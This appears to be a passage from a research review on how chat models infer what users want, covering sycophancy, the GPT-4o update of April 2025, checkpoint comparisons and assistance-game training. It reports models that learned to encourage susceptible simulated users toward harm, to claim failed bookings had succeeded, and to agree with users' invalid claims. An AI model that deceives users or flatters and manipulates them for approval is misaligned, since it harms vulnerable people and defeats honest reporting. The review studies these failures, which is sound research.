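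In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The reward model's weights and the candidate responses stayed the same, but the responses selected by its scores were now less sycophantic. Its scores could therefore reflect a goal that the user had stated, but without that statement, it scored responses as if the user cared less about the truth.

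Later data suggest that the preference for agreement is weak overall but depends on who is judging. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human comparisons. They counted how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, and subtracted how often it agreed less. They also labelled the user's claims as valid, invalid or something in between, because agreeing with a valid claim isn't sycophantic.

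| Claims in the conversation | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Agreement with invalid moral claims did best, by 23 percentage points, in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses in their own conversations. HH-RLHF comes from paid crowdworkers, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries in a project to study diverse values. The pattern fits the idea that people reward agreement most when their own conduct is in question, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and the models that wrote the responses.

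A model could learn sycophancy even from data that contains little flattery. If most of users' claims are valid, raters will usually be right to prefer agreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may learn from this that agreeing is generally rewarded. It would then agree with invalid claims too, without having learned anything about what individual users want to hear.

The instructions given to AI judges can introduce the same link. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on rubrics emphasising these values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that suppressed them.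 The researchers chose the values because judges tended to favour sycophancy when applying them, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of users' ratings entering the reward is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

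Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of OpenAI's testers had found the model slightly "off", but that the company released it because users reacted positively in trials.

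These users were judging responses to their own messages, so a difference between user and rater can't explain what went wrong. The timing of the ratings probably matters more, because people can click a thumbs-up as soon as they have read a response, long before they learn whether its advice was good. An angry user who gets support for sending a furious email may rate the response highly, then regret the email days later.

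The episode is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was inferring what each user wanted. Much of the change was a general shift towards supportive responses, which a model can make for everyone without inferring anything. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem partly to a default personality that could not suit 500 million weekly users. Fuelling a user's anger does require the model to detect the anger, but only so that it can mirror it.

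### Learning which users will approve

A model can also learn to treat users differently according to how they will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acts as a therapist and the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Susceptible users give high ratings for encouragement, and the others give them for sound advice. Each user's background contains hints about which kind they are, such as heavy dependence on the chatbot.

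When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. Their small number doesn't protect them, because the model can respond to hints about who is susceptible. If it couldn't tell users apart, encouragement would earn approval 2% of the time and sound advice 98% of the time, so training would favour sound advice for everyone. But if, for example, a hint is 100 times as common among susceptible users as among others, seeing it raises the odds that the user is susceptible from 2:98 to 200:98, a probability of 67%, and encouragement becomes more likely to earn approval than sound advice.

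This is the same kind of inference as with the coin of unknown bias, except that the unknown in training is how the user will rate each response. An assistance agent could use the same hint to make the opposite decision, because someone who is easily led and wants to take drugs again needs more careful advice. The trained model responds to cues, distinguishes between users and infers well, but it fails the test of goal tracking because it infers what the user will approve of instead of the user's goal.

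In other settings, the model learned to deceive users. When a booking tool failed, it told them that it had made the booking. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the trained model began steering users away from booking. Standard tests of sycophancy often showed no change after training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Tests on typical users can easily miss behaviour that a model shows to so few people.

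The simulated ratings were deliberately easy to exploit, and the researchers tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters. They also note that in ordinary RLHF, a model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn to exploit weaknesses that raters share but not those of a particular person. If the user is also the rater, the model could learn to exploit that person's weaknesses.

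### What longer context and memory change

If sycophancy comes from knowing too little about the user, more information should reduce it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 students, about 90 requests per person. They then asked models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

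| Model (all 2025) | Sycophantic without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

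A memory profile is a summary of what the conversations revealed about the user. It affected three of the models much more than the conversations did, but it came with an instruction to personalise the response, which may account for much of the difference.

This rise in agreement seems to have had little to do with understanding the user. Conversations about factual questions and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the user, raised Llama 4 Scout's agreement rate by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 9. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini describe each participant's personality, and the participants rated the descriptions. Models that described a participant more accurately were not significantly more likely to take that participant's side.

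Political explanations gave a different result. Participants rated how closely a model's explanation of a policy reflected their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Context alone made no significant difference. But when Claude Sonnet 4 could describe a participant's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about 0.4 points higher than when it could not infer any political views. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the difference was about 0.2. Here the models were using the participant's opinions, which they had inferred. The prompt asked only for an explanation of one policy that the US government could implement on a given topic. It did not ask for a policy that the participant already liked.

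Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, all since replaced. They wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to an invented person and containing a claim that the model might be prone to accept. They labelled the claims in advance and counted how often a model failed to challenge one that needed correction.

A one-paragraph profile of the right person, placed just before the message, raised wrongful agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else hardly changed it, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.5 points. The matching profile raised wrongful agreement in every model, but the increase was 21 points for GPT-4o mini and only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Without a profile, the models' rates of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so sycophancy on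 this test is not inevitable.

These results fit with those of Jain and colleagues better than they first appear to. The Reddit conflicts could have happened to any student, so the user's personality was little reason to change the advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tailored each claim to a person, so the matching profile was directly relevant to it.

They also varied how open the user seemed to disagreement. Without a profile, models wrongly agreed with 34% of the claims from users who seemed closed to disagreement, 17% from the middle group and 14% from users who seemed open to it. A user who doesn't want to hear a correction needs it as much as anyone else, so this pattern looks like sensitivity to approval. However, the claims also differed between groups, so the users' openness may not explain the whole difference. The stakes made almost no difference to the average effect of a profile,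 which was 7.0 points for high-stakes claims and 6.9 for medium-stakes ones.

### Preferring a plan and benefiting from it

Approval can be a poor guide to a user's goal even without flattery. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) built an interface, Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 multi-step questions in mathematics and trivia. Language models had written two step-by-step plans for each question. Users first chose the plan they expected to help them more, then worked through one of the two, picked at random. The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if people answered faster and more accurately with it, after adjusting for differences in ability.

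The table shows how often different judges picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 56% |
| Six reward models | 51% to 60% | 51% to 53% |

The users wanted to answer correctly, and the best performers earned a bonus, but they often relied on features that were easy to see, such as a plan's length. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, most users preferred a plan to look for his biggest box-office hit. Five people who followed it searched for that phrase and landed on the page for *John Carter*, which was a flop.

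People did about equally well with the plan they had preferred and the one they had rejected. Even if different people benefit from different plans, a model that predicted each user's preference perfectly would have given them little extra help with these questions.

The percentages probably understate how accurately anyone could judge which plan was more helpful. Each plan had only about seven recorded attempts, so chance must have decided which one counted as more helpful in some pairs, and even a perfect judge would not have reached 100%. The tasks also had an unusually clear measure of success, whereas when someone asks for a birthday poem, their approval is much closer to being the goal.

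### Failed inference, or successful inference of what was rewarded

Sycophancy can be read as either a mistaken inference about the user's goal or a correct inference about which response that kind of user would reward. For example, a model might wrongly assume that a proud author wants reassurance, or it might correctly predict that the author would reward praise. Better evidence about the user should help in the first case, but it could make the model more sycophantic in the second.

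Several results fit the first reading. Cheng and colleagues used probes to read a model's assumptions about what its user is looking for, and could make the model more or less affirming by editing those assumptions. Telling a model the goal can also change its feedback. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave models scenes in which someone has to comment on a friend's cake or poem. From the models' choice of words, such as "not amazing" for a terrible cake, the researchers estimated how much weight the models put on being informative and on being kind. Instructions to be informative or to be kind shifted these weights in the expected direction, and by more than similar instructions shifted people's. The models could produce honest feedback, so if they flatter someone who wants honesty, they may have misjudged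 what that person wants.

However, stating a goal also changes what the user is likely to approve of. A user who asks for the truth will often reward it, so a model that tracks approval would also become more truthful. The same ambiguity applies to the reward model that chose less sycophantic responses after a request for truthful answers.

The effect of a matching profile is harder to explain as a failure to understand the user, because the models had more information about the person and still became more likely to accept that person's mistaken claims. A stranger's profile had almost no effect. The models' greater agreement with users who seemed closed to correction is also hard to explain as misunderstanding. Williams and colleagues provide the clearest case, because they controlled the reward and could show that the model's behaviour followed the ratings rather than the users' interests.

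*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a model's written reasoning often supports one conclusion before its final answer gives the opposite. Like the analyses of misattributed poems, this suggests that the model has the facts even when its final answer is wrong. It doesn't show what the model has inferred about the user, since it may have wrongly inferred that the user doesn't want a correction.

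A third group of results fits neither reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout agreed more after long conversations that revealed nothing about the user, and much of GPT-4o's flattery seems to have gone to every user. These look like habits the models learned because training rewarded agreement on average, much as a reward model that outputs a single score learns its raters' pooled preferences.

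The second reading has stronger evidence where a model's agreement varies with the user, particularly when users supply the reward themselves. It also follows more directly from the argument for preference inference, in which training teaches a policy to infer whatever affects its score. If paid raters read the author's request for blunt criticism and reward the response that honours it, the score depends on the author's goal. If the author clicks the button instead, the score depends on how the author feels on reading the response, because the agent's verdict doesn't arrive until Friday, too late to affect it.

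## What pretraining, reward training and assistance training each contribute

A chat model that infers what its user wants or will approve of may have learned to do so before reward training. Pretraining pushes a network to work out who wrote a text and why, because that helps it predict the next word. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses, comes between pretraining and reward training. To find out what each stage adds, researchers can give the same test to *checkpoints* of one model, which are copies of its weights saved before and after each stage.

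### How to compare checkpoints

In the report-shortening example, a researcher could measure how likely each checkpoint is to write a one-page summary, first with the request alone and then with the remark about the board's two minutes added. Under Bayes' rule, that remark should multiply the odds of a summary by eight. The numbers below are invented.

| Checkpoint | Request alone | Plus the board's two minutes | Odds multiplied by |
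|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 50% | 67% | 2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 89% | 8 |
| After reward training | 98% | 99.7% | 8 |

Here, pretraining gave the model some sensitivity to the remark, and supervised fine-tuning added the rest. Reward training left that sensitivity unchanged but made the model write summaries for nearly everyone. At the last checkpoint, the remark therefore raised the share of responses with summaries by less than two points, and a researcher who only counted summaries might wrongly conclude that reward training had removed the sensitivity.

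Pretrained models need a suitable prompt. They often continue a request instead of answering it, so a low score may only mean that the model didn't treat the text as a question. Many researchers therefore measure the probabilities that a model gives to a few fixed answers. Researchers who compare only the first and last checkpoints can't separate the effect of reward training from that of supervised fine-tuning.

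### Predicting a particular person

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained and chat versions of three open models. In many of its tasks, a model sees some of one person's answers and must predict the next. Across 76 comparisons with a fixed set of possible answers, the chat version was significantly less accurate in 35 and more accurate in only 7. The chat versions showed no such loss on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability that also put examples in the prompt, so they had not become worse at learning from prompts in general.

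The table shows accuracy before and after post-training, which covers everything that follows pretraining.

| What the model predicts | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot responses a person prefers | 38.0% → 44.6% | 52.0% → 46.3% | 36.0% → 39.5% |
| A person's answers to a values survey | 42.1% → 40.4% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 41.6% → 39.4% |
| Answers in a multiple-choice task about flights | 41.2% → 40.6% | 43.7% → 40.8% | 42.0% → 40.2% |

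Two of the three models improved at predicting a person's taste in chatbot responses, the task closest to what post-training teaches. But Gemma's probabilities became much worse, even on this task. Its average score was equivalent to giving each person's actual choice a probability of about 20% before post-training and less than 1% afterwards. The chat model made better guesses but was far too confident in them. Such a model could pass a test of cue sensitivity and still be bad at judging when to ask a question.

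Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create expectations too strong for a few examples to overturn. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, trains a pretrained model on many series of answers, each from one person or one random process. Like training on an ideal assistant's guesses, this teaches the model how far each new piece of evidence should move a prediction. On unfamiliar multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models assigned better probabilities than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 comparisons, but were more accurate in only three.

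Post-training seems to do the most harm to a model's use of evidence that builds up over an interaction. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of pretrained and post-trained models on about 10,000 decisions that people made in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. Each model predicted the person's next move. The pretrained model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models received the same plain-text prompt, the pretrained model still did better five times as often as the post-trained one, so the chat format doesn't explain the result.

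The post-trained models won more often in the first round.

| Game | First round, pretrained : post-trained wins | Later rounds, pretrained : post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 : 61 | 82 : 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 : 39 | 56 : 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 : 30 | 31 : 8 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches a model how people ought to behave. This helps the model predict a stranger's first move, but it is a poor guide once the person starts to retaliate or reward trust. An assistant faces a similar problem when a user's message makes sense only in light of earlier ones. However, predicting whether someone will reject an offer is different from helping them, and post-training was not designed to teach that kind of prediction.

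An earlier paper, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), compared Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained by RLHF. The RLHF versions were worse at predicting every kind of text in the study, including conversations between people and chatbots, and further training on the same texts did not close the gap. When generating their own text, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the pretrained models. Li, Shi and colleagues argue that a system that acts has to make its own future predictable, while one that predicts has to allow for everything other people might write.

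Later training improves how well a model explains what someone means. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed models two replies to the same question, such as a plain yes and a sarcastic one, and asked why a speaker would choose each. Pretrained models with seven or eight billion parameters scored about 6 out of 10. Scores rose after supervised fine-tuning and reached 8 or more after preference training. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the preference-trained checkpoint's explanation beat the previous checkpoint's 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 judged the explanations, so part of the gain may come from a writing style that AI judges favour, although its scores agreed fairly well with people's.

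These results are compatible. A pretrained model can already infer a good deal about a speaker. Post-training makes the model better at stating what it infers, but tends to make its spread of probabilities over what a particular person might do less realistic.

### Information that stays in place while answers change

Post-training could erase information from a model or change how the model uses it. Laubrock (2026) examined this in *Represented but misread*, using six pretrained models and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, so the results apply to inferring users' goals only by analogy.

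Probes could distinguish AI-written from human-written text in every model, though a classifier that counted words did at least as well. The models' own answers reflected the difference much less. For textbook summaries, the pretrained Gemma 3 12B rated an AI's text as more likely to be AI-written than a person's 88% of the time, compared with 68% after post-training. Sensitivity fell on average in all six model families, but only slightly in two of them. Where developers had released a checkpoint after every stage, most of the change appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and the later preference stages usually added little.

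To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint to another within each of the two models whose stages could be compared most closely. In the middle of the network, copying the activations at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the change, while copying those at the text itself made almost no difference. By that depth, each model's two checkpoints differed mainly in how they used the text when answering. In the lower layers, one of the two models had also changed how it processed the text.

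Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The pretrained Apertus model rated a true statement above a false one only 27% of the time, although a probe could separate true statements from false ones perfectly. Supervised fine-tuning raised the figure to nearly 100%. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of two models and found thousands of requests to judge whether something was true, but none to judge who had written a text.

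In another experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to a small fine-tuning run. The models then ranked new articles almost perfectly. On short chat messages they did worse than chance, at 34%, because AI-written chat messages are not marked by the same features as AI-written news articles. If the same holds for users' goals, a few thousand examples could determine whether a model acts on what it has inferred, and that training could produce the wrong behaviour in a different kind of conversation.

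Laubrock also tested how models use background information by telling them what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds that any given text is AI-written by 16. On a logarithmic scale, the pretrained models shifted their odds by only 6% to 51% of the correct amount, while five of the six post-trained models shifted theirs by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount.

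The formula for RLHF's target policy gives one reason to expect such overshooting. It divides the reward by $\beta$, so evidence that raises the reward difference between two responses by $\Delta r$ moves the log odds by $\Delta r/\beta$. If the reward model has learned that the remark about the board multiplies the odds of a summary by eight, a policy with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies them by 64. Supervised fine-tuning might produce the same overconfidence in another way. The post-trained models gave more extreme odds in general, and they did so in response to the texts as well as to the stated share.

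### Writing the user's next message

A model can expect to learn from a user's reply only if it can roughly predict that reply. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested this ability by having 11 chat models answer a question and then write the user's next message. Another model judged whether the message reacted to the answer, as a request for a shorter version would.

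When the models always chose the most likely next token, they almost never produced a genuine reaction to their own answers to school mathematics problems. The share of genuine reactions stayed at 1% or less from the smallest to the largest Qwen3.5 model, even though accuracy on the problems rose from 42% to 97%. Instead of reacting, Qwen models usually repeated the original question, gpt-oss models copied the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often wrote a plan for answering.

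Some models showed the ability under certain conditions. When the researchers let the models choose less likely words, Qwen3.5 27B reacted genuinely 22% of the time. When they cut off the end of the assistant's answer, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 1% to 55%, with messages that, for example, asked the assistant to finish the answer.

All 11 models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show which stage caused the failures. Training on single exchanges is a plausible cause, since it teaches a model to treat every user message as a new question. A model may also have information about its user that it doesn't express in this unusual role. The result does suggest that ordinary training gives chat models little practice in anticipating replies, a skill that systems need when they learn to assist.

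### AssistanceZero, step by step

*AssistanceZero* trains an assistant for a building game based on Minecraft. Only the human player sees the blueprint of the house. The two players share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, and more than $10^{400}$ blueprints are possible, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change. The assistant cannot send messages, so it has to infer the house from what the human builds.

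An action that is right with probability $p$ earns an average reward of $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$, so the assistant should change a block only if it is more than 50% sure the change is right. It is rarely that sure early in training. The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use for RLHF. PPO learns which actions earn reward without separately predicting the goal. Most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

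AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: which actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs at each location, and what the human will do next. It then searches for a good action as follows:

1. The search picks a possible action, favouring those that look promising or that it has rarely tried.
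2. It draws the human's next action from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over possible goals.
4. It repeats these steps to look further ahead, and uses the network's estimate of future reward where it stops.
5. The assistant takes an action that did well in the search.

The third step uses the formula

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

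where $h$ is the history, $h'$ is the same history with the two new actions added and $\hat p(\theta \mid h')$ is the predicted probability of each goal. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.7 at some location, placing stone there is worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

The training program has the true blueprint, so it can directly correct the network's predictions of the goal. As with the coin of unknown bias, the network learns to give each possibility a probability that matches how often it is right. Training also teaches the network to choose the actions the search favoured.

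The researchers tested the assistants on new houses with a simulated human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's block changes | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Turning off the search after training did not change these results. The network had therefore learned to infer the goal and act on it with fixed weights and no search, as a chat model would have to do.

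The researchers also imitated the first two stages of chat-model training by teaching a network to predict human builders' actions without seeing the blueprint, and then to imitate an expert human assistant. This network built 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero in the same test. The expert was recorded in only nine games, so imitation might do better with more data. The researchers did not test full RLHF, because a rater would have had to judge single actions such as a step to the left. The experiment therefore shows that AssistanceZero did better than imitation and PPO, but not how it compares with reward learning.

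Real players then built the same house with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Players particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls one block too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It treated one action as evidence about the whole wall. Chat models often fail to make this kind of inference when a later message should change an earlier answer.

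### Rewarding a reply for what follows

CollabLLM, which Wu, Galley and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings part of this approach to language models. It simulates several ways the conversation might continue after a response, and scores the response by how well those conversations go. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ is the response and $f$ is a simulated continuation, the score is an average:

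$$\text{score}(m \mid h) = E_f\big[\,R(h, m, f)\,\big]$$

A clarifying question can therefore score well, provided the simulated user answers it and the model then makes good use of the answer.

Shekkizhar and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3.5 2B, a small chat model, using conversations about 200 hard mathematics problems. They tried it once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. Neither version trained the model to write users' messages.

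| Version of Qwen3.5 2B | Accuracy on school mathematics | Genuine user reactions, instruction-following test | Genuine user reactions, health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 63% | 1% | 37% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40% | 48% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67% | 10% | 47% |

Rewarding a model for later turns made it better at anticipating users as a side effect. Fine-tuning had a larger effect than reinforcement learning, but it also made the model worse at mathematics, which reinforcement learning did not. The test covers one small model, and writing a believable reply falls short of inferring a goal.

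### Goals as editable sentences

A Minecraft blueprint is fixed before the game starts, but people often work out what they want as they talk. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) replace the single hidden $\theta$ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change, and call the result an Open-Universe Assistance Game. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12, and then rule out dairy. The assistant's reward is the number of current goals it satisfies.

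Their system, GOOD, writes these goals as sentences. It works by prompting an existing language model, with no new training. After each exchange, it proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation and removes sets that no longer fit. In one version, the language model then compares the sets in pairs, and GOOD scores each set by its share of wins. For example, a set with six points for wins and two for losses scores 0.75. GOOD acts on sets with high, stable scores and can use the conversation to find out more about the others.

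These scores rank the possible goals but are not a posterior. Two nearly equivalent sets could both score 0.9, but the probabilities of competing goals can't sum to more than one.

A system that represents goals as sentences can choose only among the goals it has generated, and a separate test shows that this limits the method. On 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing pairs of candidates always found the right answer if it was among them, while asking for the likeliest candidate worked about 60% of the time. When the model had to write the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than with the other methods.

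Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on shopping, household and programming tasks with simulated users. In every area, at least one version matched or beat a model that simply read the whole conversation, at a somewhat higher cost. GOOD also scored much higher for interpretability, but the scoring penalised any system that did not display its goals. GOOD writes its goals as readable sentences, so a user could in principle correct a wrong one, but at present only the system edits them, and the researchers leave user correction to future work.

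### Comparison on the four conditions

| Condition | Ordinary chat models | AssistanceZero | CollabLLM | GOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue sensitivity | Respond to many cues but often miss earlier ones | Extends what the human has begun to build | Starts from a chat model that already has some | Proposes new goals after each exchange |
| Posterior-like updating | Uneven, and often too confident | Predicts a probability for every block and revises it after corrections | Gets no direct training in it | Ranks and removes goals, without true probabilities |
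| Acting on uncertainty | Ask little, and often about the wrong things | Gains by waiting when unsure, but cannot ask | Earns reward for questions that improve later turns | Can ask about goals with low scores |
| Goal tracking | Sometimes follow approval instead | Earns reward only for matching the blueprint | Depends on how developers score the conversation | Acts on stated and inferred goals, with no reward of its own |

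AssistanceZero comes closest to an assistance agent, partly because its task is easy to score. A program can check every block against the blueprint, so the assistant can't earn points by flattering the player. Few requests to a chat model come with a specification that a program can check the response against.

### The simulated user and other obstacles

Real people are too slow and expensive for the millions of practice conversations in assistance training, so developers have to simulate users, and the assistant learns to interpret what the simulated users say. Suppose that simulated users who want a one-page summary are eight times as likely as the others to mention the board's two minutes, as in the earlier example, but that real users who want one are only twice as likely. With a real user, the remark should raise the probability of that goal from 0.6 to 0.75, but the assistant will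 raise it to 0.92. It will then answer when it should ask, and tests with simulated users won't reveal the mistake because the assistant performs perfectly with them.

*AssistanceZero* shows how hard it is to simulate a human well, even in a game. The researchers measured how much of a house each simulated human could build alone and compared the results with those of real players.

| Simulated human | Completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
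|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO to build well | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Trained to imitate people | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The simulation that aimed only to build well was far too fast and predicted people's next actions poorly. The imitator predicted people's actions well, but its small errors added up and slowed it down. Combining the two worked best, and most of the best assistants were trained with such combined models.

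Shekkizhar and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that current simulated users are also too cooperative in conversation and inflate assistants' scores. An assistant trained with simulated users who always answer clearly will overestimate the value of asking questions. Post-training may have made chat models worse at playing the user, since the pretrained models in the strategic games predicted people better as the interaction went on. Fine-tuning a pretrained checkpoint on real users' messages might therefore give a better simulation.

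The Minecraft researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, to give PPO a clearer signal. They warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building.

Computation also limits how well an assistant can do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Their algorithms guarantee an average reward of at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks with more interactions. Their bound on this shortfall is proportional to $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of interactions, so halving it takes 16 times as many. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game. These are worst-case results, and real conversations may be easier, but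 the running time grows with the number of possible actions, and the number of possible replies in English is enormous.

### How multi-turn rewards narrow the gap

If developers hold the simulated user's behavior constant, an assistance game becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the user's goal is hidden. RLHF becomes the same kind of problem if its reward covers the whole conversation and each simulated user has a goal that the model can't see. *AssistanceZero* outlines such a scheme for chat models. Each practice conversation would start from a written task description that only a simulated user and a judge receive, and the judge would score whether the conversation had completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

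A developer using this scheme would still decide how to score success before training the policy, as in separated reward learning. But the highest-scoring policy would be an assistance agent for those simulated users.

Rewarding whole conversations doesn't guarantee that training will find this policy. The model trained on questions about financial tables still rarely asked when only its final answer earned reward, and PPO failed in Minecraft for a similar reason. In both cases, the model rarely tried the behaviour that would have earned reward. AssistanceZero avoided this problem by learning to predict the goal as a separate task. Developers could train a chat model the same way, because in a simulated conversation they know the goal the model has to infer.

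The judge's instructions would then matter more than the number of turns. If the judge scores the result against the task description, the model scores higher by finding out what the user wants. If the score is the simulated user's rating at the end, longer conversations also give the model more time to learn what that user likes to hear.
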